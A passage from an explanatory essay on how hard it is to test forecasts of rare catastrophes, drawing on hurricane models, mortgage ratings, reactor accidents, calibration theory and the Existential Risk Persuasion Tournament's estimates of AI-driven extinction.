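RMS objected that its model was never meant to predict the number of landfalls in a particular five-year period. It told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that the model gave a probabilistic estimate of the number to expect "on average, over many five-year periods". That is a reasonable description of a probability, but 2006–2010 happened only once, and RMS had urged insurers, regulators and rating agencies to use the new rates for those years. If one five-year period can't provide evidence against the forecast, clients also had little evidence for it when they raised their prices.

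EQECAT argued that the result depended on the starting year. Losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, slightly more than the three models projected. Robert Muir-Wood of RMS had made a similar point after two quiet seasons, suggesting that Pielke add the average of the past five years to his chart (Pielke 2007, *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation*).

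Their figures are right, but the 2004 and 2005 seasons can't be used to test these models, because the models were built in response to them. A fair test can include only seasons after the forecast. Pielke asked Muir-Wood whether RMS still stood by its forecast of losses 40% above average for 2006–2010. That was a better question than which year to start counting from, since RMS had specified the years in its forecast.

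Florida's regulators were more cautious about RMS's five-year model than many of the company's clients were. A state commission must approve any model that insurers use to set homeowners' premiums. RMS submitted the five-year model in 2006 but withdrew it, and the commission later certified the version with the long-term average, according to Claims Journal. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, did not need this approval and could use the five-year model's higher rates. The *Herald-Tribune* estimated that the change of model opened an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and the money they needed.

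Higher estimates can help insurers who want to raise prices, and Pielke thought this gave RMS at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. That doesn't show that RMS chose its number for that reason. The three firms used different methods and all estimated increases of 35–40%, though they were all reacting to the same two severe seasons.

### What the firms did next

AIR was the first to retreat, in 2007, when it stopped forecasting sea temperatures and instead offered a model for years when the ocean is warm, without claiming that the next five years would be warm. AIR Worldwide's *The Near-Term Fallacy* later criticised other firms for continuing with near-term forecasts despite "a dismal track record". EQECAT hardly changed its increase of 35–37%.

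RMS held a second panel in 2006. Its seven scientists produced rates within 1–2% of the first panel's for most measures, but three of them had also been on the first panel, in Bermuda. In October 2008 another panel expected only 20% more major landfalls than the long-term average, down from about 40%, according to a newspaper report reposted by Climateer Investing (2008). By 2009 RMS had cut its projected losses to 25% above average.

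By then the panels were choosing among models that RMS had built. *Five Year Prediction of the Number of Hurricanes* (Jewson, Bellone and colleagues, 2009) describes these models as a broad range of views. Pielke, who sat on the 2008 panel, said that monkeys would have reached the same result. He has a point, because the forecasts from 20 of these models ranged from about 8% below the historical average to 43% above it. Experts who spread their votes at random over such a list would also have forecast more hurricanes than average.

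RMS eventually replaced the panels with a formula that weights 13 models by their past skill. Slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society (2013) meeting describe one version. Each model predicts every five-year period from 1950 to 2010 without using data from that period, the best model for each period earns a point, and the points become weights. This removes the experts' opinions from the calculation, but a model can still earn points by luck, since some will fit the past by chance if there are enough to choose from. For example, Pielke found that the number of goals in the English FA Cup final had a correlation of 0.33 with damage in the following hurricane season.

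*Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, a study of hurricane insurance by philosophers of science, reports that the record contains only about 300 storms, a third of them major. Different scoring rules can also favour different models. The study also reports that some insurers dislike the models' averaged result so much that they multiply it by a safety factor, which managers choose without any clear principle.

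In 2017 the formula produced a forecast below the long-term average for the first time. RMS (2017) expected 1% fewer hurricane landfalls than average for 2017–2021, and 6% fewer major ones. After several quiet Atlantic seasons, some of the best-scoring models implied that the busy period was over. Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria then made 2017 one of the costliest seasons on record.

RMS's *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2018) defended the forecast. In the model, warm seas still made the most extreme losses more likely than usual, even with fewer storms, so a season like 2017 did not contradict the forecast. But RMS also calculated that a single major US landfall in 2018 would bring the next forecast back above average, so the estimate contained little information about the next five years.

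By the National Hurricane Center's count, 15 hurricanes struck the mainland United States from 2017 to 2021, six of them major. RMS's 2017 rates implied roughly eight, three of them major. RMS had planned to update the forecast before 2021, so clients didn't have to rely on it for all five years. Still, its forecast was far too high after two violent seasons and far too low after several quiet ones. Both times, RMS would have done better to stay closer to the average, or, the second time, to use the average itself.

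### Mortgage securities that were supposed to be safe

The experts overstated the danger in the hurricane case. Before 2008, rating agencies understated the risk of mortgage-backed securities, and their error was far larger.

Banks created mortgage-backed securities by pooling thousands of home loans and selling the right to the repayments in slices. The lowest slice takes the first losses, and the top slice loses money only after those below it are gone. Rating agencies graded the slices from AAA downwards. Standard & Poor's attached default probabilities to its grades, so outsiders could later compare these with actual defaults. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made this comparison in 2011 for American subprime securities (backed by loans to borrowers with poor credit) issued from 2005 to 2007.

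| Rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share that had defaulted by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.2% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.2% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.1% |

The ratings ranked securities correctly by risk, since those with lower grades defaulted more often at every step. But the ratings were very poorly calibrated. A-rated securities defaulted more than 300 times as often as Standard & Poor's had assumed.

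Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) did even worse. A CDO pools slices of other securities, often slices rated BBB, and divides the pool into new slices. The forecaster Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's gave AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, and that about 28% did.

The failed assumption was that the loans would mostly go bad for separate reasons. Suppose a CDO holds 100 slices, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top investors lose money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the top investors have about a 1 in 50 million chance of losing money. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each slice has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. Each slice still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the top investors now lose money about one time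 in ten. American house prices fell by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2012, and borrowers across the country defaulted together.

Thousands of defaults are weaker evidence than they appear because they all belong to one housing crash. They show that the rating agencies were wrong about that crash, but not how often such crashes happen. The banks that sold the securities also paid the agencies' fees, which gave the agencies a reason to rate the securities generously.

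The failure looks much larger when measured by downgrades than by losses. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's, another agency, had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. But a downgrade is a change in the agency's opinion, and investors may still be repaid in full. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later calculated that AAA-rated mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, which is still far too much for an investment that was supposed to be almost riskless.

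### Reactor accidents and how to count them

Engineers estimate the danger from a nuclear reactor by listing the ways its equipment could fail and multiplying the probabilities along each chain of failures. The result is a core-damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that overheating damages the fuel. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency later set a target of 1 in 10,000 for existing reactors.

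By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so. The two frequencies imply about 0.7 and 1.5 core-damage accidents in that time. Sources differ on how many actually occurred.

| What counts as an accident | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Each site: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
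| Each reactor: the same, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Each reactor, including small and experimental ones | About 10 | About 1 in 1,500 |

If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so counting by site, which gives three accidents, does not contradict the target. Counting by reactor gives five, and five or more independent accidents would happen only 1.6% of the time. But the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors. A defender of the calculations can therefore count Fukushima once, though a critic can answer that a good calculation should have included the tsunami and that many left out earthquakes and floods.

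Defenders also want to exclude Chernobyl, whose Soviet design differed greatly from the American reactors in the 1975 study. That is fair if they also exclude the years that Soviet reactors ran safely. Likewise, a critic who includes the partial meltdown of the experimental Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 should include the safe years of other experimental reactors.

Stopping the count of meltdowns in March 2011, the month of the Fukushima accident, makes the record look worse. No power plant has had a meltdown since then, and the world's reactors have now run for a combined total of more than 20,000 years, which lowers the rate to about 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year. This is still well above the calculated frequencies. But operators changed their equipment and procedures after each accident, so the average over the whole period may overstate the present danger.

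### Catastrophe bonds and cyber losses

Catastrophe bonds provide a continuing record of predicted and actual losses. Investors who buy one receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Before the sale, a modelling firm calculates investors' expected annual loss. Anyone can add up these figures for all the bonds on the market and compare the total with what investors lost. In 2025 the market was worth more than $50 billion and the average expected loss was roughly 2–3% a year, so the models implied losses of more than $1 billion in an average year.

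Bondholders' best-known loss of 2025 came from a World Bank bond that covered Jamaica. The bond paid out if the air pressure at a hurricane's centre fell below set thresholds in defined areas around the island. Hurricane Melissa's pressure fell well below them in October, and Jamaica received the full $150 million. The wildfires in Los Angeles that January cost insurers about $40 billion but caused only modest losses to bondholders, and no hurricane struck the mainland United States that year.

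Most years should come in below the expected loss, as they do with Swiss Re Institute's trend, so losses below that level do not show that the models are too pessimistic. Many of the bonds also cover Florida, where one large hurricane could cost investors more than a decade of ordinary disasters would. The absence of such a hurricane from the record is weak evidence about its probability.

Insurers have much less evidence about cyber attacks. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared several vendors' models of the insured loss that has a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded in any year. The estimates ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. The highest estimate is about twice the lowest, but if cyber losses had the same tail as the fat-tailed risk in the earlier example, those two models would differ threefold on the probability of any given extreme loss.

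No known cyber event has cost insurers close to $15 billion. The most useful recent test was an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The modelling firm CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, estimated $540 million to $1.08 billion for large American companies alone. Even though the event had already happened, CyberCube's highest figure was almost four times its lowest. The loss was at most a tenth of the smallest 1-in-200 estimate, so we can't use it to tell which vendor was right about extreme losses.

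## How many outcomes would it take to test a small probability?

It takes several hundred independent outcomes to tell an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, and for many catastrophes there is only one outcome a year. Even with a larger sample, some common ways of judging forecasts reward exaggeration, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can still pass a calibration test.

### Fifty years without a catastrophe

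If a catastrophe has the same chance p every year, and the years are independent, the probability of fifty years without one is (1 − p)^50.

| Annual chance | Probability of fifty quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.605 |
| 0.1% | 0.951 |

Fifty years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against an annual probability of 10%, but they favour 0.1% over 1% by only 1.6 to 1 (0.951/0.605). Someone who initially thought 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now give 0.1% a 61% chance. Experts who gave either of these two figures can still claim that the record supports them.

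A quiet record does put a rough ceiling on the risk. Statisticians usually take the value of p at which the chance of seeing no events in n trials is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n years, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its annual probability at about 3/n. Fifty years without a catastrophe therefore give an upper limit of about 6% a year. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 years without one, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

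No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Those 81 years put a ceiling of 3.7% on the annual probability of nuclear use, which would still mean a 31% chance in the next decade. Power reactors have run for about 5,500 reactor-years since Fukushima without a meltdown, which puts the ceiling for a meltdown at about 1 in 1,800 per reactor per year. It would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to show in this way that reactors meet the international target of 1 in 10,000.

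A risk of zero would have produced the same record, so the ceiling is not an estimate of the risk. If a campaigner warns of "up to 3.7% a year", that figure mostly reflects how short the record is.

### Hundreds of questions to separate 1% from 0.1%

Suppose the true probability is 0.1%. A forecaster who says 1% can expect a Brier score only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 worse than one who says 0.1%, a gap small enough for luck to hide easily. The better forecaster gains 0.000099 on the other each time nothing happens and loses 0.0179 each time something does, so one event cancels her gains from 181 questions where nothing happened.

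A more efficient method compares how probable the outcomes are under each figure. A quiet outcome favours 0.1% over 1% very slightly, by 0.999/0.99, or 1.009 to 1. An event favours 1% by 10 to 1. The logarithms of these ratios add up over independent questions, so if 0.1% is true, each question contributes on average

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) = 0.00674

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20 = 3.00, so reaching it takes about 3.00/0.00674 = 445 questions. If 1% is true, each question adds an average of 0.01407 in favour of 1%, and 213 questions are enough, because events happen more often and each one is strong evidence for 1%. The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs of probabilities.

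| Probabilities to separate | Questions needed if the lower is true | Questions needed if the higher is true |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 133 | 139 |
| 1% and 10% | 42 | 21 |
| 1% and 5% | 121 | 73 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 445 | 213 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 4,470 | 2,135 |

The pair in the top row comes from Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They point out that each question has only one outcome, yes or no, so it takes many questions to tell even a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one.

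All these numbers are averages, and a tester could be unlucky. If the true probability is 0.1%, 445 questions have a 64% chance of producing no events, which would favour 0.1% over 1% by 56 to 1. A single event would cut that to less than 6 to 1. If the true probability is 1%, 213 questions still have a 12% chance of producing no events, which would favour 0.1%, the wrong figure, by about 7 to 1.

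Grading mistakes can also hide the difference. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and look up the answers a few months later. When an expert checked 100 of the answers, one "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have been thrown out. That grading is accurate enough to compare forecasts of 30% and 60%. But if a grader records 1% of non-events as events, things with a true probability of 0.1% will seem to happen about 1.1% of the time. Careful grading by hand took 13 minutes per question, or about 96 hours for 445 questions.

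### When outcomes share a cause

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If one cause can trigger several events, a tester has less evidence than the number of questions suggests. For n questions in groups of m, where any two outcomes in the same group have correlation r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how many questions a likelihood test needs. If events have a 1% chance each and a correlation of 0.1 within their group, then once one happens, the chance of each other event in the group rises to about 11%. That seems plausible for banks that hold the same assets or power companies that run the same software. At this correlation, 445 questions in groups of 20 provide only as much information as 153 independent ones, so the tester would need about 1,290 questions instead of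 445.

Adding more questions about the same cause soon stops helping. If the correlation between questions is 0.1, a group of any size provides no more information than ten independent questions. Bosse and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by making their questions diverse, but 121 of the 1,499 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. Although these questions covered different things, the collapse of one ceasefire could have changed many of the answers. If the correlation between them was 0.1, all 121 provided about as much information as nine independent questions.

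### Scoring only the disasters that happened

People usually ask who saw a disaster coming only after it has happened, which rewards forecasters who always raise the alarm. Suppose a financial crisis strikes one year in ten. A careful forecaster gives it a 10% chance every year, and an alarmist gives it 90%. We can compare them by Brier score, where lower is better. In the crisis years, the alarmist scores 0.01 and the careful forecaster 0.81. Over all years, the alarmist scores 0.73 and the careful forecaster 0.09.

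*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem in a simulation. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part that varied more. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and used it as her forecast. An "unconditional" forecaster always gave the long-run average. An "extremist" also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes to every forecast.

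| Forecaster | Average error, all 10,000 outcomes | Average error, outcomes in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist does worst overall but best on the extreme outcomes. Most of those outcomes were extreme because the unpredictable part happened to be large, which the perfect forecaster could not have known. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes much easier to predict, the perfect forecaster did best on the extreme ones too. Many catastrophes are hard to predict, so judging forecasters only by the catastrophes that happened is likely to be seriously misleading.

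Forecasters judged this way can be punished for honest forecasts. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

Giving disasters extra weight, without ignoring the quiet years entirely, causes the same problem in a milder form. If an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by w whenever the disaster happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets her best expected score by saying

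w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

With p = 1% and w = 10, her best answer is 9.2%.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome, for example by collecting all the times a forecaster said 10% and checking how often the event followed. Tichy gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts average sales for thousands of products. Even if the forecasts are perfect, every product that sells nothing on a given day will seem to have had too high a forecast, since an average can't be below zero. Similarly, every disaster that happens will seem to have had too low a probability, unless the forecaster said 100%.

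For forecasts that cover a whole range of losses, Lerch and colleagues describe scores that emphasise large losses without rewarding exaggeration. One averages the Brier scores for many loss thresholds, giving more weight to the higher thresholds. The evaluator fixes the weights in advance and scores every year, including years without large losses. These scores again rank the perfect forecaster first. But in several of the simulations, they distinguished good forecasts from bad ones no better than the ordinary logarithmic score did.

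### The far end of the tail

A forecast can score well and still be wrong about the most extreme losses. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves this by mixing two forecasts. To illustrate, suppose the true risk is the thin-tailed one from the earlier example, which has the same average yearly loss as the fat-tailed one, $100 million. One forecaster describes it exactly, and another forecasts a mixture of 99.9% thin-tailed and 0.1% fat-tailed.

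| Yearly loss above | True chance | Chance in the mixed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $200m | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| $1bn | 0.0045% | 0.0051% |
| $10bn | effectively zero | 1 in 5 million |

The two forecasts give almost the same probabilities for ordinary losses but very different ones for enormous losses. Their expected logarithmic scores differ by at most 0.001 a year, so it would take at least 3,000 years of independent data to favor one over the other by 20 to 1. Cutting the fat-tailed share to 0.01% would raise that to about 30,000 years.

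However small the fat-tailed share is, it accounts for nearly all the probability of losses above a high enough threshold. Adding any amount of the fat-tailed risk therefore gives the mixture that risk's tail index, 1.5, but the expected score changes only gradually as the share grows. Brehmer and Strokorb show that this happens with every proper score with a finite expected value, including those that give extra weight to extremes.

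They also note that decision-makers often need something less extreme than the tail index, such as the loss that has a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded in a given year. Scores can assess forecasts of that loss, but there may still be too few outcomes to test them. Even if an insurer estimates the level exactly, there is a 78% chance that no loss will exceed it in fifty years. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on machine-learning forecasts, lists both the scores' insensitivity to tails and the need for large samples among its limitations.

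### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

The clerk in the river example was calibrated although he knew only the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing even the base rate.

If a forecaster's method involves no chance, an opponent who knows the method and controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Each forecast will then be at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency. But if the forecaster chooses at random between nearby forecasts, such as 49% and 51%, the opponent can't tell which side of 50% the forecast will be on.

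Foster and Vohra (2011) prove in *Calibration* that a suitable random method always exists. If the opponent had to announce her plan first, including any random choices she intended to make, the forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day. Rounding it to, say, the nearest percentage point would keep him very nearly calibrated in the long run. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, implies that he has a random method that does equally well without seeing her plan.

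The method needs many forecasts and quick feedback. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that the calibration error of such methods shrinks like 1/√T after T forecasts, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many forecasts. Forecasters can collect that many outcomes for rain or share prices, but not for catastrophes. Someone could still use the method to build a reputation on everyday questions, then use that reputation to make untested forecasts of catastrophes seem credible.

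Using a different test doesn't help much. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that pass or fail a forecaster after a fixed number of outcomes and almost always pass one who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who knows the rules can pass any such test with the same high probability. Keeping the rules secret doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

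*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that such a forecaster can't cheat. But the test requires his whole method, including what he would have predicted after events that never happened, which a panel of experts could hardly supply.

Switching to another score doesn't solve the problem either. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts calibrated under the Brier score are also calibrated under every other bounded proper score, a class that excludes the logarithmic score. Their result also shows why calibration is useful. If forecasts are calibrated, a client who always takes the best action for the stated probability could not have done much better by consistently treating "30%" as some other number, though she might have done much better with a more informative forecaster.

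Comparing forecasters is therefore more informative than testing one alone. Suppose an ignorant forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and an informed one says 90% on some days and 10% on the others. It rains on 90% of the days when the informed forecaster says 90%, which shows that the other's 50% was too low on those days. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart turned this idea into a formal test that ignorant forecasters can't reliably pass, according to Foster and Vohra. The test helps only if at least one of the forecasters is informed.

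### Experts who blur what they know

An informed expert can also pass a calibration test without being candid. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities but profits from what her client does, such as a financial analyst who earns commission on one of the assets she rates. The client trusts her as long as she looks calibrated. In the paper's example, the weather has an 80% chance of staying the same from one day to the next, and the client checks three sets of forecasts over ten days. The Brier scores in the table are calculated from the example's data.

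| Forecasts of rain | Calibration test | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 80% or 20% | Pass | 0.16 |
| Blurred: 60% or 40% | Pass | 0.24 |
| Extreme: 100% or 0% | Fail | 0.20 |

The blurred forecasts pass even though they have the worst Brier score. Jain and Perchet show that an expert can pass in the long run by giving the same forecast for cases with different true probabilities, as long as that forecast matches their average.

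A forecaster could exaggerate the probability of catastrophes and still look calibrated by mixing them with ordinary events. Suppose she gives a probability of 10% to each of 100 events. Ninety are ordinary events with a true probability of 11%, and ten are catastrophes with a true probability of 0.1%. About ten of the 100 events will happen, so she will look calibrated despite having overstated the probability of each catastrophe a hundredfold. Checking the catastrophes separately would keep the ordinary events from hiding this, but ten forecasts are far too few for a test.

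In Jain and Perchet's model, an ignorant expert can also pass the test, but an informed one can generally profit more because she knows which cases to merge. Their results assume that failing the test carries a very large penalty. Analyst firms face no such penalty today, since hardly anyone tests their predictions.

### Histories that nobody could observe

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. By the rule of three, this gives a ceiling of about 1 in 67,000 for the annual chance of extinction from natural causes. But people could only have observed a history in which they survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this makes the past look safer than it was, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow".

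Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a huge asteroid impact, and such an impact kills everyone nine times out of ten. Five hundred planets escape impact, and 50 of the 500 that are hit still have inhabitants afterwards. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants to study the past, only 50 (9%) have an impact on record, although the true rate was 50%.

Critics reply that survival is itself evidence of low risk. If 1,000 other planets each have a 10% chance of impact, 900 escape and ten of the 100 that are hit have survivors. An inhabitant who finds no impact on record could be on any of these 900 safer planets or on any of the 500 dangerous ones that escaped. Her evidence therefore favours low risk by 1.8 to 1, the same ratio as if every impact left survivors. Ćirković and his colleagues would take her survival as given and compare only the records of survivors. Among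 planets with survivors, 99% of the safer ones and 91% of the dangerous ones have no impact on record, so her evidence would favour low risk by only about 1.1 to 1.

Philosophers still disagree about whether an observer should treat her own existence as evidence. The dispute matters most for old natural dangers. For engineered pathogens or advanced AI, the record is too short to provide much evidence about the risk, whichever view is right.

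### Pooling rare events of different kinds

A tester can avoid waiting centuries for one kind of catastrophe by collecting forecasts of many kinds of rare events, such as dam failures, bank collapses, large blackouts and coups. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 such events within the next year, about five should happen. If about five do happen, that is strong evidence against a true average of 0.1%. If none happen, that is strong evidence against 1%. The test would take a year, provided that the events don't share causes and the tester chooses them and sets the grading rules in advance.

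Existing question sets are not well suited to testing small probabilities. Bosse and colleagues originally planned to discard questions that an AI forecaster put below 2% or above 98%, because they considered these questions trivial. They kept the questions only because there were so few, but a test of small probabilities needs hundreds of them.

Pooling tests only the average forecast, which can be right even when every individual forecast is wrong. If 450 of the 500 events have a true probability of 0.5% and the other 50 have one of 5.5%, the average is still 1%. The tester could look for such errors by checking each kind of event separately, but the samples would soon be too small again.

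Testing a pool of events also provides almost no information about any single event in it. Suppose one of the 500 events is a global catastrophe whose true probability is 10% instead of 1%. The expected number of events that occur rises only from 5 to 5.09, which is too small a change to detect.

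## Does short-term accuracy show whose catastrophe estimates to trust?

Short-term accuracy has so far been little help in choosing between estimates of catastrophe. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but forecasters who do well on questions that resolve within a few years might deserve more trust on extinction too. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with participants in its 2022 tournament and found no link between their accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Other studies have found forecasting skill, in one case over 25 years, but even there the better forecasters gave almost the same long-range probability of nuclear war as the rest.

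### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted both accurate predictions and arguments that would improve other people's predictions. Participants therefore forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

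The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Four months of discussion barely narrowed these gaps, although participants could earn money by persuading others. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill did not produce the hoped-for agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they were unlikely to be embarrassed soon by a forecast for 2100. Some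 participants had more mundane explanations. One recalled that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten most of the subject.

The medians also depend on who joined and who stayed. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A different group of equally qualified experts might have given a much lower median or a higher one.

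### What the first 38 outcomes showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

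But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

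The biggest surprises were in AI, where systems did better than most participants expected on three standard tests and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to these results.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
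| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of these results favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The four results are not independent, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would give 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If that faster progress were their only cause, they would count as roughly one result and favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

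The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, and there it made their forecasts more accurate. Their AI results may therefore partly reflect specialists' optimism about their own subject.

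The AI results are also weak evidence about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by giving a 50% chance that sufficiently powerful AI would exist by 2100, and a 0.76% chance that such AI would then cause extinction. If the test scores convinced her that powerful AI was certain to arrive by 2100, her estimate would double to 0.76%, still only about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what such AI would do. Earlier arrival might also leave less time for safety work and so make extinction more likely once powerful AI exists, but we can't tell from the test scores how much more likely.

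### What the missing correlation can show

The Forecasting Research Institute correlated participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A modest link could easily have gone unnoticed. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant, and luck in the scores makes any real correlation look smaller:

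observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, the study could easily miss a true correlation of 0.3, which would show up as 0.15, but would almost certainly detect one of 0.6, which would show up as 0.3. So the result is good evidence against a strong link between accuracy and views on catastrophe, unless luck accounts for more than three quarters of the variation. Luck probably played a large part, since there were only 38 questions and several shared causes.

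The choice of questions may matter more than their number. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes a similar finding that the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. If two forecasters give the same probabilities on every question that resolves by 2024, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about 2100, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

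Even a clear correlation would not have settled the question, because skill at forecasting test scores two years ahead may not extend to unprecedented events. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on existential risk forecasts is slow and that there are few good short-term proxies for the outcomes that matter. People can also reach opposite conclusions by choosing different forecasters to trust. The tournament's superforecasters gave lower estimates of AI risk than its experts, but another commenter named forecasting groups with excellent recent records, including Samotsvety and Metaculus, whose estimates of AI catastrophe were higher than the average superforecaster's. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was small and that the selection could be biased.

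More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the groups' forecasts do differ clearly on a few of them. For example, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the median expert gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

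### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

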